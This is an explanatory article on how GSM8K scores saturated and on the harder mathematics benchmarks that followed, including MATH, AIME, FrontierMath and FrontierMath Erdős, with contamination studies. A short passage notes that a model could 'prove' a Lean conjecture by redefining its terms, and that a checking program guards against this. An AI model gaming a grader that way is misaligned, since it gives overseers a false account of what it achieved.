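# GSM8K saturation and the harder mathematics benchmarks that followed

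## How did GSM8K scores rise above 90%, and why did laboratories stop featuring them?

GSM8K (Grade School Math 8K) is a benchmark of about 8,500 arithmetic word problems that researchers use to compare language models. OpenAI released it in October 2021, when the company's best system solved a little over half the problems. Seventeen months later, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 92%, and within another eighteen months the company no longer considered GSM8K useful for comparing leading models. Developers moved on to competition problems (the MATH and AIME benchmarks), then to research-level problems (FrontierMath), and finally to questions that no mathematician had answered.

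### The problems and the scoring rule

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a test meant to be easy for people but hard for the models of the day. The team paid freelancers to write problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic and require nothing beyond early algebra. Earlier collections often reused one template with different names and numbers, so the team told writers to avoid repeating settings and measured how similar the problems were to one another. Other workers then solved each problem independently, and the team fixed or discarded those whose answers disagreed, though a small share of faulty problems remained. About 7,500 problems, each with a written solution, are for training. The test set has 1,319 (*Spherical Brownian Diffusion for Language Modeling*, 2026).

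One of the problems concerns a Mrs. Lim, who milks her cows twice a day. Yesterday she got 68 gallons in the morning and 82 in the evening. This morning she got 18 gallons fewer than yesterday morning. She sells some of the milk at $3.50 a gallon and has 24 gallons left. How much did she take in? The reference solution has four steps:

- This morning's milk: 68 − 18 = 50 gallons
- All the milk: 68 + 82 + 50 = 200 gallons
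- Milk sold: 200 − 24 = 176 gallons
- Revenue: 176 × $3.50 = $616

The benchmark score is the percentage of test problems for which the model's final number is correct. A model that ends on 616 gets the point even if its reasoning is wrong. If it misreads "18 gallons fewer" as 18 gallons and arrives at $504, it gets no credit, even if every later step is correct.

### The starting score in 2021

Early scores depended heavily on whether models wrote out their steps. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 models, training them further on the 7,500 training problems. A version with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is the usual measure of its size) scored 20.6% when it wrote out its steps and 5.2% when they trained it to give only the answer.

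For the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, the team plotted its results on a chart. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, list them as 35% after fine-tuning and 55% with the addition of a verifier. A verifier is a second model trained to judge whether a proposed solution is correct. The procedure runs as follows:

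1. Fine-tune one model, the generator, on the training problems.
2. Let the generator write 100 solutions to each training problem, and label each solution right or wrong by its final number.
3. Train the verifier on the labelled solutions, so that it outputs a probability that a given solution is correct.
4. For each test problem, generate 100 new solutions, score them all with the verifier, and return the one with the highest score.

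The generator gets only two passes over the training problems. With more training, its single best guess keeps improving, but its 100 guesses become more alike, which leaves the verifier less to choose from.

A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model without one, a gain that Cobbe and colleagues equated with a thirtyfold increase in model size. They extrapolated that fine-tuning alone would need a far larger model to reach 80%. The 6-billion-parameter system got worse with more than about 400 candidate solutions per problem, probably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. A large generator with a small verifier also did better than a small generator with a large verifier, so the team suspected that verifiers often relied on rough cues and did not check the reasoning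 closely.

OpenAI reported in its announcement that a small sample of 9-to-12-year-olds scored 60% on a test from the dataset, while its system scored 55% on the same problems.

### Getting more out of the same model

In 2022 Google researchers matched the verifier system without any task-specific training. They put eight solved problems before the test question, with the working written out in ordinary sentences, which led models to write out their own intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*). PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, scored 17.9% when the examples gave only answers and 56.9% when they showed the working.

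Chain-of-thought prompting seems to help because the model writes its reasoning in sentences before it answers. Wei and colleagues tested three simpler explanations on LaMDA, an older Google model that scored 6.5% with bare answers and 14.3% with a chain of thought. To check whether the benefit came from writing down the equation, they had the model write only the equation before its answer, and it scored 5.4%. To check whether longer output helped by allowing more computation, they replaced the reasoning with a row of dots, and it scored 6.4%. To check whether the examples helped the model draw on relevant facts from its training, they moved the reasoning after the answer, and it scored 6.1%.

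The model also has to be large enough for a chain of thought to help. PaLM's 8-billion-parameter version scored slightly lower with a chain of thought than without one (4.1% against 4.9%), while the 62-billion-parameter version rose from 9.6% to 29.9%. Smaller models wrote fluent reasoning that made no sense.

The scoring rule ignores reasoning, so a model could get credit for a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning. Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's correct solutions and found sound logic in all but one or two. Of 50 wrong solutions, 46% were nearly right apart from a small error, such as a miscalculation or a missing step.

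The worked examples helped but were not necessary. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) reported that PaLM's GSM8K score without examples rose from 12.5% to 43.0% when it was prompted to reason step by step.

Wang and colleagues then gave up the assumption that a model should answer once. They sampled 40 chains of thought per problem, with enough randomness that the chains differed, and took the most common final answer. This is majority vote, or self-consistency. For sampled answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$ the chosen answer is

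$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a),$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the $i$-th answer equals $a$ and 0 otherwise. There are many ways to get Mrs. Lim's revenue wrong, and they lead to different numbers. A model that reaches 616 in only 15 of 40 attempts still wins the vote, so long as no single wrong number turns up 15 times.

PaLM went from 56.5% to 74.4% this way, and OpenAI's code-davinci-002 from 60.1% to 78.0%. The method needs no second model or extra training, but it takes 40 times the computation per problem. It does little for a model that solves few problems to begin with. UL2, with 20 billion parameters, went from 4.1% to 7.3%. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability PaLM assigned to the chain, but this gave 74.1%, no better than the unweighted vote. They concluded that PaLM's probabilities did not distinguish its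 good solutions from its bad ones, which also explains why earlier teams had trained verifiers.

### Better training, and the table of scores

In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) changed the model itself, rather than relying only on prompting and voting to draw on what it had already learned. They trained PaLM further on 38.5 billion tokens (word fragments) of scientific papers and of web pages that contain mathematical notation, taking care to keep the formulas intact. The resulting model, Minerva, scored 58.8% with one answer per problem and 78.5% with a majority vote of 40 answers.

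This raised the largest model's GSM8K score surprisingly little, from PaLM's 56.5% to 58.8%. The 62-billion-parameter version gained far more, going from 33.0% to 52.4%, and the largest model went from 8.8% to 33.6% on the much harder MATH benchmark. A plausible explanation is that the largest PaLM could already do the arithmetic in GSM8K, and that its remaining errors had other causes.

GPT-4 crossed 90% in March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives its score as 92.0%, using a prompt with five examples and a chain of thought. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored 57.1%, and the best earlier system, a version of Chinchilla with GSM8K-specific training and reranking of its answers, scored 87.3%. A footnote adds that OpenAI included part of the GSM8K training set in GPT-4's pre-training data. This did not leak the test problems, but GPT-4 had seen many more GSM8K problems than the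 five in its prompt.

After that, scores had little room to rise. *ChatGLM* (2024), a report on a family of Chinese models, lists two versions of GPT-4 Turbo at 95.7% and 95.6%. In April 2024, *Achieving >97% on GSM8K* (2024) reported the result given in its title.

| Date of paper | Model | Method | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2021 | GPT-3 family, 6B | Fine-tuned, answer only | 5.2% | Cobbe and colleagues |
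| Oct 2021 | GPT-3 family, 6B | Fine-tuned, written steps | 20.6% | Cobbe and colleagues |
| Oct 2021 | GPT-3, 175B | Fine-tuned, written steps | 35% | Wang and colleagues |
| Oct 2021 | GPT-3, 175B | Fine-tuned, verifier picks from 100 | 55% | Wang and colleagues |
| Jan 2022 | PaLM, 540B | Eight examples, answer only | 17.9% | Wei and colleagues |
| Jan 2022 | PaLM, 540B | Eight examples, chain of thought | 56.9% | Wei and colleagues |
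| Mar 2022 | PaLM, 540B | Chain of thought, majority of 40 | 74.4% | Wang and colleagues |
| Mar 2022 | code-davinci-002 | Chain of thought, majority of 40 | 78.0% | Wang and colleagues |
| Jun 2022 | Minerva, 540B | Chain of thought, one answer | 58.8% | Lewkowycz and colleagues |
| Jun 2022 | Minerva, 540B | Chain of thought, majority of 40 | 78.5% | Lewkowycz and colleagues |
| Mar 2023 | GPT-4 | Five examples, chain of thought | 92.0% | *GPT-4 Technical Report* |
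| Jun 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo (Nov 2023 version) | Chain of thought | 95.7% | *ChatGLM* |
| Jun 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo (Apr 2024 version) | Chain of thought | 95.6% | *ChatGLM* |

(The dates are those of first posting, and revisions added some of the results later.)

The scores in the last column were obtained under different conditions, so they don't form a single trend. With the same parameters, PaLM scores anywhere from 12.5% to 74.4% depending on the prompt and the use of majority voting. The 2021 systems were trained on thousands of GSM8K problems, whereas PaLM's prompt contained eight examples, none of them from the dataset. The 2021 systems could also use a calculator for arithmetic, while Minerva could not. A calculator made little difference to PaLM, however. When Wei and colleagues applied one to its solutions afterward, its score rose from 56.9% to 58.6%.

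PaLM's 56.9% and GPT-4's 92.0% are the closest to a fair comparison, because both scores come from prompting with a few examples and a chain of thought. The 35-point gain reflects both a better model and better training data, but OpenAI's report does not disclose the model's size or training method, so readers cannot work out from it how much each contributed.

### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near its ceiling and its scores no longer distinguish them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) require both conditions in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They call a benchmark stagnant, rather than saturated, if the top models are tied at 40%, because a new kind of model may still score higher. Human performance is not part of the definition, because models can all outscore people and still differ measurably from each other.

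For GSM8K the second half comes down to a short calculation. Treat the 1,319 problems as a sample from all the problems of that kind that someone could have written. The standard error of a score $p$, which is the typical size of the error due to the luck of the draw, is

$$SE(p) = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

On GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, a score of 95% has a standard error of 0.60 percentage points, and a score of 96% has one of 0.54. The standard error of the difference between them is $\sqrt{0.60^2 + 0.54^2} \approx 0.81$ points. The gap of one point, or 13 problems, is not statistically significant by the usual 95% criterion, which requires a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors, or about 1.6 points. By contrast, the verifier's 20-point advantage in 2021 was more than ten standard errors.

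This treats the two scores as independent. A more sensitive test for two models that answer the same questions uses only the problems that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. The weaker model misses 66 problems and the stronger one 53. If at least 38 of those misses are shared, the 13-problem gap is statistically significant. But the test requires problem-by-problem results, so a reader who has only two percentages from two companies' announcements, quite possibly obtained with different prompts, cannot run it.

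GPT-4 Turbo's score on MATH rose from 64.3% to 73.4% between the November 2023 and April 2024 versions, while its score on GSM8K fell by 0.1 percentage points. Someone who followed only GSM8K would have concluded that the model had not improved at mathematics.

Akhtar and colleagues turn the idea into an index between 0 and 1. They divide the gap between the scores of the first- and fifth-ranked models by its standard error, call the result $R$, and compute $e^{-R^2}$. Of the 60 benchmarks they examined, 29 scored 0.7 or more, which they class as high saturation. The class labels deserve some caution because they depend on how the index accounts for the number of problems. If GSM8K's top five models ran from 96% down to 95%, the index would be about 0.22, or "low", using all 1,319 problems. By default, though, the index uses the square root of the number of problems, to keep a few enormous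 test sets from dominating, and this would raise GSM8K's result to about 0.96, or "very high". In their own checks, changing this setting barely altered the ranking of the benchmarks but moved most of them into a different class.

### The laboratories move on

OpenAI announced its o1 model on 12 September 2024 in *Learning to reason with LLMs*. The company wrote that GSM8K and MATH were "no longer effective at differentiating models" and instead reported results on AIME, a competition for strong high-school students.

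Part of the reason was o1 itself, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning (repeated attempts, with reward for success) to think at length before it answers. Wei and colleagues had prompted PaLM with examples to make it produce a chain of thought, and OpenAI went further by training o1 to use one well. According to OpenAI, o1 learned to notice and correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones, and change its approach when stuck. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues had described it as a significant challenge that models had no mechanism for correcting a mistake made partway through a solution.

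OpenAI also used the older techniques on the harder test, AIME. It reported o1's score for a single answer, for a majority vote among 64 answers, and for the best of 1,000 answers as ranked by a learned scoring function, which is how the 2021 verifier was used.

A remark that the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog puts the change at about the same time: laboratories were still using GSM8K in their model releases in 2024, and went on to saturate MATH and then AIME. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, found this to be a general habit. They collected the results that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published on 52 benchmarks, and saw that once a family of models did well on one, the developer's later releases tended to use it less or drop it. At least one family had passed 80% on 27 of the 52. (That is a looser bar than saturation, since models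 at 80% and 90% are easy to tell apart on a test of GSM8K's size.)

A missing score alone is weak evidence that a benchmark is saturated. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 reported neither MATH-500, a subset of MATH, nor MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The paper suggests that such gaps are often deliberate and reflect saturation, but adds that a developer may also omit a benchmark because of cost or market positioning. GSM8K's case requires less guesswork because OpenAI explained why it stopped featuring the benchmark.

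### Where GSM8K is still in use

In 2026 GSM8K scores still appear in reports on base models, which have had general pre-training but not the later training that turns a model into an assistant. *No Second Run* (2026) reports a score of 92.80% for 801-30B-A3B, a base model with 30 billion parameters. This was the highest score among the seven models compared, and about the same as GPT-4's in 2023.

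GSM8K scores still vary widely among very small models. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model meant to have only 300 million parameters, lists base-model scores from 0% for Gemma-3 270M to 58.38% for Qwen3 0.6B, with its own model at 26.00%. Qwen3 0.6B slightly exceeds PaLM's 2022 chain-of-thought score with roughly a nine-hundredth of the parameters, though it is unclear how much of that comes from training data that resembles the test.

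Small models' GSM8K scores also remain sensitive to the evaluation method. *Limite 1B* (2026) reports that its base model scored 80.52% when answering directly and 46.10% in thinking mode, even though thinking raised its score on MATH-500. The paper tentatively attributes the drop to its prompt, whose examples followed the style of MATH. Finding the answer in the output also takes care. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) used a variant of GSM8K with better rules for locating the final number, and applied both a strict and a flexible version of them.

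GSM8K also serves as a quick check of whether a model still works after engineers compress it by storing each parameter with fewer bits. *A Tilted Bowl Is Not a Slippery Slope* (2026) compressed models that run the same block of layers repeatedly, and used only the first 100 test problems for its main comparison. The standard error on 100 problems can reach five points, which is tolerable when checking for outright collapse. Developers of more capable models have less use for GSM8K even for this purpose. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compared the compressed and uncompressed versions of NVIDIA's 2026 model on tests of software repair, web browsing and graduate-level science.

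## What replaced GSM8K, and what happened to each replacement?

MATH was the first benchmark to take over from GSM8K, although it was released seven months before it. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced MATH in March 2021 in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, where the best model solved 6.9% of the problems. Cobbe and colleagues knew of MATH when they wrote GSM8K, but thought it was too hard to give a useful measure of progress at the time.

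### MATH

MATH has 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing, each with a difficulty level from 1 to 5. Many require insight as well as careful arithmetic. In one, Tom has a red marble, a green marble, a blue marble and three identical yellow marbles, and the solver must count the different groups of two he can choose. There is one group with two yellow marbles and there are $\binom{4}{2} = 6$ groups with two different colours, so the answer is 7. A solver who overlooks the word "identical" gets $\binom{6}{2} = 15$.

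As with GSM8K, only the final answer counts. A program extracts it, irons out differences in notation, and compares it with the reference answer.

MATH went from too hard to too easy for language models in three and a half years. Minerva scored 33.6% in 2022, GPT-4 Turbo scored 73.4% in April 2024, and OpenAI reported 94.8% for o1 that September.

Many recent scores come from MATH-500, which consists of 500 of the 5,000 problems in the MATH test set. OpenAI researchers created it in 2023 when they moved the other 4,500 into the training set to get more training data for a verifier. The smaller test takes less compute to run but is less precise. At a score of 95%, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points on 5,000 problems and 1.0 on 500, so differences between strong models become too small to measure sooner on MATH-500.

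### AIME

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) lasts three hours and has 15 problems. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which makes grading trivial and lucky guesses rare.

The first problem on one of the 2024 exams concerns Aya, who walks 9 kilometres each morning and stops at a coffee shop. At a speed of $s$ kilometres per hour, the outing takes 4 hours, including $t$ minutes in the shop. At $s + 2$ it takes 2 hours 24 minutes, with the same stop. How many minutes does it take at $s + \tfrac{1}{2}$? The stop cancels when one outing is subtracted from the other:

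$$\frac{9}{s} - \frac{9}{s+2} = 1.6, \quad\text{so}\quad s(s+2) = 11.25 \quad\text{and}\quad s = 2.5.$$

So the first walk takes 3.6 hours, which leaves 24 minutes for coffee. At 3 kilometres per hour, the walk takes 180 minutes, and adding the 24 minutes for coffee gives the answer, 204. This is about as easy as AIME problems get, since they become harder through the exam.

The exam has two versions each year, so a full year's set has 30 problems, each worth 3.3 percentage points. Developers usually average several runs, which reduces the noise from a model's inconsistency but not the noise from having so few problems.

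On the 2024 exams, OpenAI reported 12% for GPT-4o and 74% for o1 with one answer per problem. o1's score rose to 83% with a majority vote among 64 answers, and to 93% when a learned scoring function chose the best of 1,000. The difference between 12% and 74% is far too large to be noise from the small number of problems.

A year later, models had little room left to improve on the AIME. The research group Epoch AI sorted 2025 competition problems by difficulty, mostly using results from MathArena, a project that tests models under uniform conditions. Several models scored above 95% on problems 1 to 13 of the two AIME exams. GPT-5 had the top score on the last two problems of each exam, at 69%. It solved each of those four problems at least once in four attempts, so it mainly lacked reliability. In December 2025, OpenAI reported a perfect score for GPT-5.2 on the 2025 exams.

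Harder competitions make inconvenient benchmarks. The International Mathematical Olympiad has only six problems a year, and contestants must write proofs, which people have to grade. Experimental models, including Google's Deep Think, already solved five of the six problems in 2025.

### FrontierMath

Epoch had released a harder test before models ran out of AIME problems. FrontierMath, which came out on 7 November 2024, consists of original problems that the group commissioned from more than 60 mathematicians and kept mostly private. henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, describes its levels:

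- **Tier 1:** hard undergraduate or olympiad problems, with more advanced tools allowed
- **Tier 2:** advanced graduate problems
- **Tier 3:** exploratory research problems of the kind a doctoral student meets early on
- **Tier 4:** short research projects, mostly by professors and postdocs, who spent some weeks on each and condensed the result into one question

FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3 had 300 problems at first, and Epoch AI added 50 more as Tier 4 in July 2025. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

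A program still grades the answers. The model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, often an integer or an algebraic expression, and gets one point if the answer is correct. It can run code along the way and use up to a million tokens, input and output combined.

Such answers are hard to guess, but a model can sometimes find one without doing the mathematics that the author intended. At Tier 4's launch, models had solved three of its problems across all runs, and henry notes that these solutions rested partly on correct assumptions that the models had not properly justified. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro later solved a problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work. The problem's author had not known of the preprint. The rules allow models to look up papers,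 and finding the right one is a research skill, but not the skill the author meant to test.

The first models scored under 2%. The table gives some of the later results. In June 2026 Epoch corrected errors in 42% of the problems, so the v1 and v2 scores are not comparable.

| Date | Model | Version | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2024 | Best at launch | v1 | under 2% | – |
| Jul 2025 | Best at Tier 4's launch | v1 | – | about 5% |
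| Late 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | v1 | – | 13% |
| Jan 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | v1 | – | 31% |
| Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | v1 | 50% | 38% |
| Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | v2 | 87% | 88% |
| Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | v2 | – | 97.6% |

Single-run scores like these reflect both how many problems a model can solve at all and how often it succeeds on those. Epoch AI tried to separate the two with pass@N, the share of problems solved at least once in N attempts. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that over 32 runs of GPT-5, pass@N grew more and more slowly and seemed to level off below 50%. Pooling every run of every model raised the share of problems solved at least once to 57%. A few months later, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1 to 3 in a single run, about as much as GPT-5 seemed able to reach with any number of attempts.

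GPT-5 Pro solved six FrontierMath Tier 4 problems in each of two runs, and eight distinct problems across both, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4: Battle Royale* reports. GPT-5.2 Pro then scored 31%, up from the previous record of 19%, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. It solved 11 of the 13 problems that earlier models had solved, plus four new ones. By GPT-5.4's release, models had collectively solved 20 of the 48 problems.

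GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of Tier 4 in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives its score as 98%, and henry gives the more exact 97.6%. The corrected tier has 43 problems, two of them public, so this matches 40 of the 41 private ones. Astra also solved the last problem in the tier that no model had solved, and Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated, henry reports. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote that problem, said that earlier models had always looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own.

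Tier 4 also meets the other half of the definition of saturation, that scores no longer distinguish the best models. Henry lists Claude Fable 5 at 90.2%, one problem more than the 88% in the table. Astra's lead over it is three problems out of 41. By the calculation used earlier for GSM8K, that is about 1.4 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of 1.96. (The formula is only rough for so few problems and scores so close to 100%.)

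### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Every benchmark described so far was limited to problems whose answers someone already knew. Unsolved problems remove that limit. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) argue in *FrontierMath Erdős* that success on an open problem directly measures whether AI can advance a research field, and that a model cannot have memorised a full solution that does not exist. But graders have no answer key for such problems.

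Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* consists of problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. It began in early 2026 with a pilot set of 14. One problem is to find a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have a particular pattern of symmetries, the Mathieu group $M_{23}$. Mathematicians believe such a polynomial exists but have never found one. If a model proposes a candidate, an ordinary computer can quickly test it.

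Other problems require a construction that works for every positive integer, which no program can test exhaustively. For these, the model submits an algorithm, and Epoch runs it on integers that have no known construction and are too large for brute-force search. Passing is strong evidence of a general solution, though not a proof.

The mathematicians who contributed the problems rated them from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough". They guessed that the person best placed to solve a problem would need between a few weeks and ten years of full-time work to have a 50% chance of solving it, but stressed that these guesses might be no better than noise.

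In Epoch's first trials, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think generally solved easier variants with known solutions, so they could interpret the task, but they solved none of the real problems. They sometimes resorted to numerical optimisation and sometimes stopped after identifying the problem as open. Epoch's initial evaluation of GPT-5.4 Pro also produced no solutions, but outside users soon got the same model to solve one of the problems, on hypergraphs, which shows that a failed evaluation can depend on how hard the evaluators tried.

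The set does not produce a score for comparing models, because Epoch removes each problem once anyone solves it. Failures are also hard to interpret, because some of the objects may not exist. Adamczewski and Bloom cite an estimate that 10–40% of the 50 problems then in the set cannot be solved as stated. Epoch also withdrew two problems in July 2026 because their checking programs could have missed correct solutions.

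### First Proof

Most research mathematics ends in a proof of a general statement, and a short program cannot test a proof. The First Proof project uses human referees instead. Its problems come from mathematicians who have solved them in their own research but have never published or posted the short proofs. The problems are therefore known to be solvable and are new to the models.

In the second round the organisers ran four AI systems on ten problems. Thirty expert referees reviewed the 39 submissions without knowing who had written them, and could ask for minor or major revisions as a journal would. For seven of the ten problems, at least one submission received a passing grade. Adamczewski and Bloom conclude that problems of this kind may already be too easy for current systems.

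People can judge originality, exposition and citations, which a program that checks a number cannot. But human review is laborious. With two or three referees per submission, ten problems required roughly 80 to 120 reviews, and the organisers would have to repeat the process for every new model.

### FrontierMath Erdős

Epoch's next benchmark replaces the referees with Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Its problems come from a website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogues questions posed by Paul Erdős (1913–1996). In September 2026 the site listed 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved.

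AI systems had already solved a number of Erdős problems, but the count alone meant little because some of the problems are central to their fields, while others were obscure and could be solved with routine methods once somebody tried. Bloom had criticised using the full list as a benchmark for this reason. For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom chose the open problems that seemed hardest and most interesting, each of which would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved it. Bloom roughly estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five problems of that calibre.

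The selection yields 68 conjectures. Three of them concern the Hadwiger–Nelson problem of finding the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians know the answer is 5, 6 or 7, so there is one conjecture for each value. A model can earn credit by proving or disproving a conjecture, which avoids the difficulty with objects that may not exist.

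Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) sets out the procedure, which is the same for every model:

1. The model receives a conjecture in Lean, with mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers. It has no internet access.
2. It works without human help and writes a Lean proof of the conjecture or of its negation.
3. A separate program, Comparator, confirms that the proof concerns exactly the original statement and adds no assumptions beyond Lean's standard ones. It then rechecks every step.
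4. If the proof fails, the model can keep working until it has spent $300 or 72 hours.

Comparator requires the original statement because a model could otherwise "prove" a conjecture by redefining one of its terms. Lean also makes the task harder, so a model could have the right idea and still score nothing. A written proof can cite a known theorem, but if Lean's library lacks that theorem, the model has to prove it too. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős question, the unit distance conjecture, its written proof took 18 pages, and a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

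Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reported the first results on 1 September. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, or 3%. Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none. With one attempt each, a difference of two problems is too small to rank the models, so at launch the benchmark's scores were bunched near the bottom, rather than near the top as on GSM8K.

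Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and varied set-ups. These do not count towards its 3% score, but they show how much that score depended on the rules. The table covers all attempts on the problems Astra solved.

| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
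| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved the two problems from the official run every time. Every solution to the other three problems it solved cost more than $300, so the standard budget would have stopped those attempts before they finished. Epoch's 172 attempts on the remaining problems all failed despite the larger budget. The whole effort cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run.

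On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented a large collection of results from an unreleased model, and Epoch says these results solved many of the benchmark's problems at once. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, including those solved in Epoch's own attempts. This total includes solutions by anyone, with any budget and any amount of help, so it is not comparable with Astra's 2 of 68.

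None of the models Epoch had tested by then could have learned these solutions in training, because their published training cutoffs were in June 2026 or earlier. For later models, Epoch plans to drop the conjectures solved before their training cutoff and compare the models on the rest. After October's results, 51 conjectures remain.

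## How far do leaked questions and wrong answer keys distort the scores?

A benchmark score can be too high because the model saw the test questions in training, or because it learned the style of the questions without the skill behind them. Errors in the answer key also distort scores, mostly lowering them by marking correct answers wrong. On GSM8K, prior exposure seems to have raised the scores of some small models by up to 8 percentage points and those of the leading models by almost nothing. The largest distortion came from errors in FrontierMath's answer key, which led Epoch AI to correct or remove 42% of the problems.

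### A fresh copy of GSM8K

GSM8K has been public since 2021, so its problems could easily end up in training data scraped from the web. One way to measure the effect of this contamination is to write a new test that closely resembles the old one and see whether scores fall. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) at Scale AI, a company that produces training and test data, did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*.

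Their test, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems. Annotators looked at three GSM8K problems with a given number of steps and wrote a new one with the same number, without help from a language model. Other annotators solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem where the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 survived this check and a final audit. The team then dropped 170 so that the answers were about as large as GSM8K's, because models make more mistakes with larger numbers.

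A lower score on GSM1k would mean little if its problems were harder, so the team compared the two sets in several ways:

- Annotators who saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems and 4.1 GSM8K problems.
- Two old models that could not have trained on GSM8K did about equally well on both. (This is a weak check, since one of them, GPT-2, solved under 1% of either set.)

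Zhang and colleagues tested more than 60 models. The table shows the four largest drops and three of the leading models of the time.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 |
| Command | 44.7% | 38.3% | −6.5 |
| Xwin-Math-13B | 66.0% | 59.6% | −6.4 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 |
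| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% | +1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 |

The drop from GSM8K to GSM1k is uncertain for any individual model because it depends on the worked examples in the prompt. With different examples, the drop for Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct shrank from 6.2 points to 2.3. But some families, notably Microsoft's Phi and most of Mistral's models, did worse on GSM1k at almost every size.

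The leading models may have held up because their developers filtered the training data more carefully, or because they could solve such problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Even the models with large drops had learned more than a list of answers. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved half of the new problems.

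The team also looked for direct signs of memorisation by measuring the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test set. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. The Llemma models showed hardly any drop, even though their published training data contained a few GSM8K problems. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops, yet assigned the text a comparatively low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that some developers overfitted indirectly, by training on similar problems or by releasing whichever version of a model scored best on GSM8K.

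### The 2024 AIME exams

AIME doesn't need a specially written copy because there is a new exam every year. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) compared models' scores on the 2025 exams with their scores on the 2024 exams, which had been online for a year. It used human results to adjust for difficulty. A model that matched the score of the top 10% of contestants in one year should roughly match the score of the top 10% in the next.

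Many models scored higher on the 2024 exams than this predicted, often by 10 to 20 points. QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, exceeded the prediction by about 40 points. The gaps were much smaller on HMMT, a less prominent university-run competition, which is consistent with AIME problems having leaked into training data.

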